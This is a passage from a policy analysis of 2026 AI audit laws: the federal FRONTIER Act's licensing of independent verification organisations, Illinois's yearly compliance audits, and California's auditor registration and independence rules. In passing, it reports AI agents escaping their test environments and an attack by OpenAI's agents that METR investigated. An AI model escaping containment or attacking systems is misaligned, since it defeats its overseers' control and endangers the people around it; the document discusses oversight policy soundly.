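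The value of an audit depends largely on how specific the rules are. Section 4(a) itself requires only information about how the developer handles each subject, so a vague promise of "appropriate" safeguards could meet it. A federal rule could instead specify what a filter must cover and when someone must test it, and an auditor could then check both.

The drafting leaves two gaps here. First, Trahan's office describes frameworks as "conforming to" the minimum requirements, but section 4(a) contains no such condition, and the fines in section 4 are for violations of that section. A court would probably find the duty implied, since the minimum requirements would otherwise bind nobody, but one extra line in the bill would settle it. Second, the compliance auditor has to compare the company's conduct with its framework, but not the framework with the federal minimum. An IVO would presumably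 notice a shortfall at a very large developer, but officials would have to read the other developers' frameworks themselves.

### Getting and keeping a licence

The bill moves licensing from the director of CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also write the licensing rules within 180 days of enactment. It provides no money for this work. The only fees it authorises are for a register of large developers, and they may cover only the register's cost. The June draft was more realistic because it included $100 million a year and a power to charge auditors and developers.

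An applicant must show that it is independent "from the artificial intelligence industry". Read literally, this would exclude every applicant, because AI companies pay IVOs for their work. The Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules would have to limit how much income an IVO may receive from the industry and how many former industry employees it may have. The explicit bans on cross-ownership and on fees that depend on the result apply only to the unlicensed compliance auditor. The Under Secretary could and should extend them to IVOs.

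As in June, the applicant must also submit a plan of its methods, and the government must find every element adequate. The plan has to name any subcontractors and give the technical qualifications of everyone who would do the work. Allowing subcontractors helps small or general firms, because an IVO could hire biologists for one part of an assessment and security specialists for another, as long as it takes responsibility for the whole assessment and the subcontractors follow the same conflict rules.

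Supporters of the bill like this arrangement because it keeps technical detail out of the statute. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal yet for governing frontier risks, partly because licensed organisations can change their methods as capabilities and good practice change. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, argues that verifiers are accountable for real outcomes because the government can revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

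### When an assessor misses something

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO has verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards. Unlike the June draft, the July bill makes an exception if the IVO can prove that it identified the failure in a report and recommended corrections that would have been adequate. The IVO must also prove that the failure was due to the developer's refusal to carry out those corrections, with no deficiency in the IVO's own work.

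The exception is fair to an assessor whose client ignores it. It also reduces a perverse incentive in the June draft, which discouraged an IVO from reporting a change in its earlier verdict because the report gave the government a reason to revoke its licence. A supplementary report now counts as identifying the failure. But the IVO still loses its licence if the original verdict was mistaken, however careful its work was, unless officials interpret "deficiency" generously.

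An IVO's licence is safer when a developer ignores its advice than when the developer follows it. Suppose an IVO finds a weak filter and recommends a better one. The IVO keeps its licence if the developer does nothing and the weakness persists. But if the developer installs the recommended filter and attackers get past that one too, the IVO can lose its licence, because the developer has not refused anything and so the exception does not apply.

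This pushes an IVO towards over-caution. It can easily list 80 possible weaknesses and recommend the strictest remedy for each, and any of these might later keep it from losing its licence. The developer and officials would then have to work out which five matter, and readers would soon stop taking alarming reports seriously.

Commercial pressure, however, favours leniency. The developer chooses its IVO and can replace it, and it will not like paying for 80 criticisms. A strict IVO is more likely to lose a client, and to lose it soon, than a lenient one is to lose its licence, because most missed weaknesses never come to light. A model with a 2 per cent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe will usually get through the year without one, and the assessor who approved it will look competent. Fathom's appeal to real outcomes is weakest for such risks, because the disasters may never happen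 even when the safeguards are poor.

The rule would therefore make assessors careful only if somebody checked their work before a disaster exposed the mistakes. Section 5(h) allows such checks, because it keeps the June draft's power to order a repeat assessment. An IVO that expected a competitor to repeat one in five of its assessments would have good reason to get them right. The bill requires no minimum number of repeats.

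Whether firms would enter the market depends on how often they expect to be wrong. Suppose that 5 per cent of favourable findings are mistaken, that the mistakes are independent, and that all of them come to light. An IVO with one client writes two reports a year and has a 74 per cent chance of keeping its licence for three years. An IVO with four clients writes eight reports a year and has a 29 per cent chance. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chances are 94 per cent with one client and 79 per cent with four.

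Detection would be far from complete in practice, so these figures exaggerate the danger. They still show that the rule penalizes firms for growing, in a market that badly needs capacity, and that the danger is greatest at the start, when methods are immature and error rates are high. A firm might still enter, because the bill guarantees demand and keeps the June draft's broad protection from lawsuits, but a cautious firm would wait for others to go first.

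Defensive reports seem the most likely result, along with slow entry of assessors into the market in the early years. The Under Secretary could reduce both problems by revoking licences for work below the standard of a competent assessor, and by treating problems missed in good faith as a reason to improve the methods. The bill leaves some room for this because officials decide whether a model "failed", but Congress would do better to write the standard of competence into the bill.

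Under Section 7, Congress would at least learn if the market was failing. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, must report every year on how many IVOs hold licences, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others out, and how independent they are of the AI industry. The first report is due a year after enactment. Since the licensing rules may take half of that year, the report could well describe a market of one or two firms. Even if it found that capacity was inadequate, the duty to hire an IVO would remain unless Congress acted.

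### Referral of imminent danger within 72 hours

If an IVO determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The June draft allowed seven days and required a referral only if the developer had broken the audit rules. The duty now applies even if the developer has followed them.

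The referral could lead to an order under Section 8, which would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order could take effect before any formal finding and last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making new findings. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

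It is unclear how often IVOs would have to make referrals, because "imminent catastrophic risk" is poorly defined. It means a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now even if the harm may be years away, so almost any model that failed an assessment would qualify. Fathom reads the power more narrowly, as applying only once a catastrophe is imminent, and wants Congress to add tools for making companies close gaps earlier.

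On that narrower reading, Fathom has identified a real gap. A developer must describe its response to the IVO's recommendations within 14 days, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. But the fines in section 5 do not apply to a developer that truthfully reports it will do very little. The public can read a redacted version of a critical report, but the bill gives the government few ways to require a fix short of an emergency order.

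### The override of state audit laws

Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the targets are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly audits. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, their protections for minors, and control over their own purchases.

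The July text's override is narrower than the June draft's, which would have covered state laws on AI development generally. It is also harsher in one respect, because it has no expiry date, while the June override would have expired after three years. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His complaint matches the June draft's three-year term, but it applies more strongly to an override with no expiry date.

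The override also protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while the federal audit duty covers only large developers. A state could not require a catastrophic-risk audit of a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, even though that laboratory would not face federal audits. Because section 9 has no delayed starting date, the override would take effect on enactment, at least a year before the first federal audits had to begin.

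The word "new" could cause litigation. A state that passed its audit law before Congress acted might argue that the law's obligations are not new. The sponsors clearly meant to override existing laws, since their summary lists three of them, but judges give more weight to a statute's text than to a sponsors' summary.

### Reactions from a safety group and from OpenAI

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group for AI safety rules, titled its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, endorsed the bill. In a release that Capitol Releases reproduced, Trahan said she and her colleagues had worked with the group to address its concerns.

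OpenAI has supported a weaker form of outside auditing. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the heads of other large AI companies signed the White House accord, which AP describes as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic representative from Silicon Valley, said the same month that both the large developers and safety advocates supported third-party auditing.

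That agreement is limited, because a company can sincerely want auditors and still object to fines of $1 million a day, to the publication of their reports, or to an assessor it cannot overrule. The accord commits OpenAI to none of these. Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA, a technology trade association that wants a single national standard, was not among the nine organisations whose praise Trahan's office published in late July. Its president, Matt Schruers, said on the December panel that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. The bill leaves most of those decisions to the Under Secretary and the IVOs.

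### Where the bill stands

The House referred H.R. 9925 to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees on the day of introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action as of early September. The sponsors had split up the June draft because a single bill might have had to pass through eight committees. Saxena reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined package might be ready for a vote in December.

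The November elections changed those plans. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and they will control both chambers from January. On 19 November, Trahan published her summary of a reworked bill. The main change is what she calls "floor preemption". State laws that protect the public more than the federal bill would stand, and weaker ones would be overridden, as *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) explains. This raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective, since a state law could require audits less often but cover more companies.

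Lau and colleagues, citing a Politico report, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. They also report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. On 1 December, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed AI safeguards in the elections and that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them.

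Going ahead without Obernolte would be risky. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so someone will have to reintroduce it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which means at least four Republicans if every Democrat is in favour. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* counts the FRONTIER Act among the bills this rule favours, because it has sponsors in both parties. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, again with every Democrat in favour. AP reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that might hold the industry back.

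A single national standard was also the main thing the earlier versions offered technology companies. If stronger state laws survive, companies have less reason to accept federal audits, and Republicans who wanted uniform rules have less reason to vote for them. Some Republicans may still support them. Lau and colleagues describe a new cross-party caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen House members, that plans to help write and advance bills.

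The Act will also face competing proposals. The National Law Review reports that Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has called for independent audits before a model's release, which would tie the timing of audits to products instead of the calendar. On the December panel, Schruers expected some federal action but doubted that it would be comprehensive. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within 12 months. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, did not expect one in that time.

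## Illinois: the first state law to require yearly audits

One audit requirement is already law, though the FRONTIER Act as introduced would override it. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law on frontier AI safety, after California's and New York's, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

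The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses almost the same size test as the June federal draft. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The Act therefore covers some middle-sized companies that the July federal bill would not, but it does not cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. A developer does not have to be based in Illinois to be covered. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, an alert by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets the Act as applying to any developer whose models people in the state can use.

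### What the auditor checks

A large developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Act, starting from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large. Section 10 requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of models used only in-house.

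Section 10 also contains duties that do not depend on the framework, and the auditor has to check compliance with all of them. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. It must send the state's emergency management agency summaries, normally every three months, of its assessments of risk from internal use. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

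The audit does not cover the duties to report serious incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers, because those duties are in other sections. A developer may comply with a federal law instead of the Illinois Act if the state's emergency management agency designates that law as equivalent. Oddly, the federal law must require audits of incident reporting to qualify, even though Illinois's own audits do not clearly include it.

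The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations. An earlier version of the bill would have required the auditor to report every instance of noncompliance it identified. Under the final wording, the auditor can leave out minor breaches such as late forms, but it also decides which breaches are material. If a company turned on its biological filter two days after release, one auditor might call that material and another might leave it out.

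### Compliance without adequacy

This is a compliance audit. Section 10 requires the developer to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before release, and the auditor can confirm that the review took place. The auditor does not have to judge whether the review reached the right conclusion, so a company with a weak filter passes if its framework does not require a better one.

Even so, an auditor can't always avoid questions of substance. If a developer promises in its framework that a filter will stop 95 per cent of forbidden requests, checking compliance means testing the filter or examining someone else's tests closely. Checking compliance with the ban on misleading statements may be harder still. Suppose a developer writes that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. An auditor who takes the ban seriously has to check whether the evaluations support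 that claim, which requires someone who understands both biology and model testing. The Act makes the task easier by excusing statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor only has to decide whether a competent team could have believed the claim.

Most of the work needs less specialised skill than an adequacy assessment. Auditors would trace approvals, sample logs, interview managers and compare dates, as they do in other industries. They would need some engineers to check whether the company tested the version it released and whether its logs are complete. Unlike in an adequacy assessment, they would not ordinarily need a team that can defeat safeguards or a view on how much risk society should tolerate.

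The law firm Cooley describes AI audits as verifying "the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures", which goes further than section 10. TechNet, a trade association that opposed the audit clause, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". That complaint would be stronger against an audit that assessed adequacy, although the words "substantially" and "material" do leave room for disagreement.

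The greater weakness is that the company decides how much there is to check. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* points out that several frameworks contain commitments too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company cannot break. Illinois has no minimum requirements like those in the July federal bill, so a developer worried about its next audit could replace a firm commitment with a vague one. It would have to publish and justify the change within 30 days, so critics could at least notice it.

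### Access, competence and independence

Criticism in the Senate did much to shape the final rules on auditors. On 13 May, the Republican leader, John Curran, told a committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). He was right about the text then before the committee, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor, filed a replacement on 19 May, and its audit provisions became law.

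| Subject | Text of 11 May | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Auditor's competence | No rule | Demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting frontier safety experts |
| Financial ties | No rule | No financial interest in either direction; no fee that depends on the result |
| Breaches in the report | Any that the auditor identifies | Material deviations |
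| State's access to the report | Redactions only where federal law requires them | Redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety as well |
| Deadline for publication | None | 30 days after the developer receives the report |

The competence rule excludes Curran's neighbour, but no official checks whether an auditor meets it before the work starts. The developer decides that first, and the attorney general could challenge the decision only afterwards, by arguing in court that the developer had not obtained the audit the Act requires. Because the rule counts experience of contracting experts, an accounting firm that hires specialists could plausibly qualify.

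Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, expected such firms to take part. He told reporters that lawmakers kept the audit clause because they had found a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms, as well as large accounting firms able to do the work. "Robust" was an overstatement in May 2026, since Brundage and colleagues had found little auditing a few months earlier. But they were looking for much deeper audits than a check of compliance with section 10, so Didech may have been more accurate about the audits his bill required.

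The independence rules set no limit on how long a developer may keep the same auditor or how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, and they do not forbid the auditor to sell that client advice. The ban on financial interests applies to the auditing firm, and the report must disclose its employees' conflicts of interest. An engineer who owns shares in the developer could therefore work on the audit, or lead it, as long as the report disclosed the shares.

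The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may restrict reading and copying in the same ways as under the July federal bill. The June federal draft also guaranteed access to staff and systems, which the Illinois text does not mention. An auditor could hardly produce the required "detailed assessment" of internal controls without interviewing the people who run them, so a sensible auditor would insist on a contract that provides for interviews and system access.

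### Publication and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The report names the people who worked on the audit and explains their methods, so outsiders can judge how thorough it was. The developer must describe and justify its redactions, and it cannot redact material to avoid embarrassment.

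State officials may ask for access to the report, but the developer can make the same redactions for them as for the public, so the people who enforce the Act may not see the passage that explains a breach. This is hard to defend, because giving officials the whole report would add little danger. They already receive confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests.

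A developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if it fails to have the audit done, breaks its own framework, makes a prohibited false statement, or fails to publish a required document or report a serious incident. Only the attorney general can sue. An audit report that the company broke its framework would give the attorney general most of the evidence needed for a case, though a critical audit is not itself a violation. The law firm Cooley warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators".

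These fines are small for the companies they cover. Unlike the federal bills, the Act does not multiply them by the day. Its separate daily penalty of $1,000 applies only to a developer that fails to file a required statement of its ownership and contacts or to correct false information in it. A developer that skipped the audit for three years would owe at most $7 million if each year counted as one violation, which is about three hours' revenue for a company taking in $20 billion a year. The Act relies mainly on companies not wanting to be seen breaking it. That may be enough for OpenAI and Anthropic, which publicly backed the bill, but it is a weak incentive for a developer that cares less about its reputation for safety.

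### Why the duty starts in 2028

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act takes effect in two stages. In January 2027, the whistleblower rules begin and large developers must start filing a disclosure statement with the state. The framework and audit duties follow a year later. Shaw Local reports that the amendments which moved the date drew on requests from the emergency management agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a non-profit that supported the audits. Neither Shaw Local nor CBS News gives a reason for the delay, but complaints in committee about missing standards probably contributed to it.

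The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". After the vote, NetChoice sent the governor a letter asking for a veto and repeating its complaint that frontier safety has neither. Accountants have general rules for planning an audit and for gathering and recording evidence, and much of that would carry over. But these rules don't explain how to test whether a company kept a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards against a dangerous model.

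CCIA (2026) also asked for a veto. It wanted the state to establish first whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how to keep them consistent and accountable, and whether they need licences. These are good questions, but a study could only partly answer the first, because some firms will enter the market only once the law guarantees them clients. The Illinois timetable is a problem because the Act assigns nobody to write the standards in the meantime. The NYU centre suggests that the emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, which the agency could do without new legislation.

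By 2028, an auditor will need a written method, staff or contractors with frontier safety experience, and a way to handle a developer's secrets that the developer will accept. Cooley advises developers to start building their governance structures early and to keep consistent records of evaluations, risk assessments and incidents. It also advises them to review how legal privilege, which keeps a company's communications with its lawyers confidential, will apply to the audit. A developer could use privilege to withhold an awkward internal review, and the audit provisions do not address this.

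OpenAI has made the most visible preparations. On the day the House passed SB 315, it released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the laws of all three states, according to Mondaq. California and New York already require frameworks, so the covered companies will have existing work to build on.

The Act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports might not appear until 2029. Late 2028 would be a better time for the first audit than January, when there would be almost nothing to examine, as under the federal timetables.

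Scott Wisor of Secure AI said that model capabilities double every four months. At that rate, they would grow eightfold between yearly audits and almost threefold between six-monthly ones. This growth matters less for a compliance audit than it would for an adequacy assessment, because good logs let an auditor find a breach from eleven months ago. But by then the company may have replaced the model, in which case the auditor's recommendation will help only with the next one.

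### California, New York and other states

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both enacted in late 2025, require frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports much like those in Illinois. Neither requires an audit, as Cooley and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* confirm. Legislators reportedly removed an audit requirement from drafts of both laws before passage. The lack of a requirement in the final laws does not prove this, since they would look the same if the drafts had never included one. Cooley's comparison covers only the enacted laws and gives no reasons for a removal.

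In the Illinois debate, Jeremy Kudon, who directs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. The $500 million threshold largely resolves this objection for now. Kudon replied that $500 million will not seem like much as the industry grows. That is fair, but a company of that size can afford lawyers.

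He also objected that Illinois had broken an understanding that three states would begin with the same rules. The audit requirement does add a cost that California and New York do not impose, but a company can meet it and still comply with their laws. On the other side, Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab argued that even the developers seem unable to predict or control their systems reliably, so accountability should start with transparency, testing and auditing but not end there.

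Three states had enacted measures on outside AI audits in 2026 by late October, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that commented on the Illinois bill. Only Illinois requires developers to undergo an audit, while California's laws concern the auditors. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study whether the state should license independent verification organisations and to recommend legislation. If the commission keeps to its expected timetable, Virginia's legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027, well before the first Illinois audits. Illinois would not require auditors to hold a Virginia licence, but a developer that hired a licensed firm would find it easier to show that its auditor was competent.

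## California: rules for who may audit

On 9 September 2026, two months after Illinois made yearly audits compulsory, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 requires them to register with the state, and SB 813 lets them apply for state recognition as IVOs. Unlike the Illinois law, neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

### Registration

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The enacted text, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, defines a covered audit as one of the controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". A check on whether a large developer follows its safety framework qualifies, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks. Adequacy assessments generally do not qualify,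 nor do model evaluations that a developer commissions out of caution. METR and Apollo Research could therefore do much of their current testing without registering.

It is less clear whether firms that audit under the Illinois Act must register in California. "State law" in a California statute normally means California's own law, and auditors must list the California laws under which they work. Both points suggest that these firms need not register. But an Illinois audit would often examine the same framework that SB 53 requires, so a firm auditing a San Francisco developer would be wise to register.

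To register, an auditor must give the agency its contact details, its certifications, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the auditing standards the firm applies and give the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information and issues a registration number. AB 1405 sets no test of competence for registration, so a person with no auditing skills could register. That person would break the law only by taking on an audit without staff who together have the necessary skills. The agency must also publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

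California auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This is more realistic than the Illinois wording, which assumes that generally accepted standards exist. But where there are none, an auditor can use any method it chooses.

### Reports and records

The auditor's report must cover the scope and results of the audit, with the documents needed to support them, and whether the developer followed its own safety standards within that scope. Where appropriate, the auditor must also suggest a remedy for each deficiency. Most usefully, the auditor must describe anything within the scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. A developer that denied the auditor access to its logs could not then claim a clean audit without contradicting the report.

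AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the developer, but it doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Illinois, by contrast, requires a public summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor must keep whatever it gave the developer, and the evidence behind its results, for at least ten years. If a model caused a disaster in 2031, investigators could find out what an auditor had known in 2029, even if the developer had since replaced the model. But the auditor's archive would be another place from which someone could steal the developer's secrets. The requirement may also conflict with the Illinois Act, which lets a developer forbid copying and restrict note-taking. A firm auditing under both states' laws would need a contract that obliges the developer to preserve the originals.

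### The independence rules

A registered auditor may not take on a covered audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably lead people to doubt its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest. The auditor also may not evaluate its own work, which includes any system, control or assessment that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the developer.

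The rules on staff are narrower. For 12 months after leaving a developer, former employees may not audit matters for which they had material responsibility or in which they took a material part. Someone who left OpenAI's biosecurity team in March could still audit the company's protection of model weights in April. This seems right because so many of the qualified people have worked for a developer.

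People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months afterward, but legislators removed that rule. A lead auditor can therefore start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit ends, and the hope of getting one could lead the auditor to soften the report even if nobody mentions a job before then.

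Like the federal bills, AB 1405 does not limit the share of an auditor's income that may come from one client. It also does not specify how to treat non-cash support. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents. A registered auditor could probably accept such credits as a cost of the job, but the developer would then influence how much the auditor could examine.

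Licensed accountants have to register too, but they satisfy the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The exemption is reasonable because accountants' rules are older and more detailed than anything in AB 1405. It is unclear whether accountants would have to follow stricter standards that the agency adopted later, because the exemption covers all the independence rules, including the duty to follow such standards.

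### An auditor that also sells security testing

Suppose an invented firm, Tarn, charges a developer $1 million a year for a compliance audit and $3 million for security testing, in which Tarn's engineers try to steal the model's weights. In its framework, the developer promises a competent outside security test every year.

Tarn cannot audit that promise, because it would have to judge whether a test it designed and carried out was competent. Using a separate team would not help, because the ban applies to the firm. Moving the testing to a sister company might help, since the independence rules don't mention affiliates, although the general ban on compromising interests could still apply.

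If the audit covers only the filter on biological requests, which Tarn has never tested, Tarn would not be reviewing its own work. But the testing contract could still give Tarn too large a stake in pleasing the developer. A $3 million contract surely would, because a harsh audit could cost Tarn three times its audit fee. A $30,000 contract would probably be acceptable. AB 1405 gives no figure, so Tarn and the developer would make the first judgement themselves, and both would want the audit to go ahead.

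The rules also have some obvious gaps. Tarn's managers could negotiate a bigger testing contract during the audit, because the ban on negotiations covers only individuals seeking employment. A Tarn engineer who had spent six months working in the developer's security department could join the audit the next day, because the 12-month bar applies only to people the developer employed. The general ban might cover either case, but only if someone complained and the agency agreed.

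A complaint would most likely have to come from inside Tarn, since its report does not have to mention the testing contract. AB 1405 protects employees who report misconduct. The agency can remove an auditor from the register, after giving it a chance to correct or contest the violation, and can refer the case to the attorney general, but the bill sets no fines.

A complete ban on selling both services to one developer would be clearer, but it would reduce the already scarce supply of auditors, because engineers who can break into a laboratory's systems are also good at auditing its security. The agency has the power to adopt further standards, so it could instead require auditors to disclose all other business with the client and cap the value of that business.

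### The voluntary tier

SB 813 adds state recognition for auditors who have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency writes the criteria and must at least consider the applicant's technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, and its freedom from the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result.

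The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that take account of its own conduct, such as false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. An IVO would not automatically lose its status if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, as it could under the FRONTIER Act, so it would have less reason to write defensive reports.

Each IVO will report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but not on what it found at particular companies. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what an auditor can realistically examine, but their employers would benefit from lenient criteria.

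*SB 813* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported SB 813 and AB 1405 as complementary measures. BSA, a software trade association, objected that California should decide where it needs independent verification before it regulates the verifiers. It also feared that companies would come to feel obliged to use a state-approved independent verification organisation (IVO) even where another check would work better.

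BSA's worry about unnecessary audits is fair for ordinary business software. For frontier developers, though, its preferred order would repeat the problem in Illinois, which imposed an audit duty before any audit standards existed. Rules for auditors do little harm if demand for audits turns out to be low.

### What a developer gains from volunteering

SB 813 gives a developer one legal reason to commission an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A law-firm alert on Mondaq calls the phrase's exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

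If attackers got past a developer's filter and their victims sued the developer for carelessness, the developer could point to the audit as evidence of care. A judge might well have allowed this without the clause, so the clause mainly removes doubt. Read literally, it covers even an unfavourable audit or one not done by an IVO. But if the auditor had called the filter weak and the developer had done nothing, the victims' lawyers would want the jury to see the report. An audit is therefore more likely to help a developer that fixes the problems the auditor finds.

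The argument for this incentive is that it brings auditors into the market. Without a legal duty, companies have little reason to pay for an audit, especially careless ones. Some voluntary business before 2028 would let audit firms hire staff and practise their methods in time for the Illinois duty.

The objection is that the state would let companies buy legal protection. A developer chooses its auditor, and a jury might give a lenient audit almost as much weight as a strict one. The objection was stronger against an earlier version of the bill. According to a summary in Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, private bodies would have certified AI systems, and certification would have given developers a legal presumption in civil cases. In general, a presumption means that the court accepts a point unless the other side disproves it.

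Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of facing a $2 billion lawsuit and would lose half of such cases, for an expected cost of $10 million a year. If evidence of an audit reduced its chance of losing to 45 per cent, the audit would save it $1 million a year. A presumption that reduced the chance to 20 per cent would save it $6 million a year, whether or not the model was any safer. The enacted clause is probably too weak to excuse much carelessness, but also too weak to create much of a market for audits.

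### The September order

Newsom sped up both laws with Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September, nine days after signing them. The order followed the attack on the AI company Hugging Face and other incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives the dates under the order.

| Step | Deadline in the laws | Deadline under the order |
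|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Agency sets up the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Unregistered firms must stop covered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

Mondaq gives the December date for the register in its list of deadlines but gives 1 May elsewhere in the same alert. Either date would let a developer consult the register before hiring its first Illinois auditor.

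The order also asked experts whether California should go further. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the options. One was to place an IVO inside each frontier laboratory to conduct regular audits, which is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI had just voluntarily pledged to accept. IVOs might also verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and test an emergency shutdown mechanism. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits of the largest developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

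### The November recommendations

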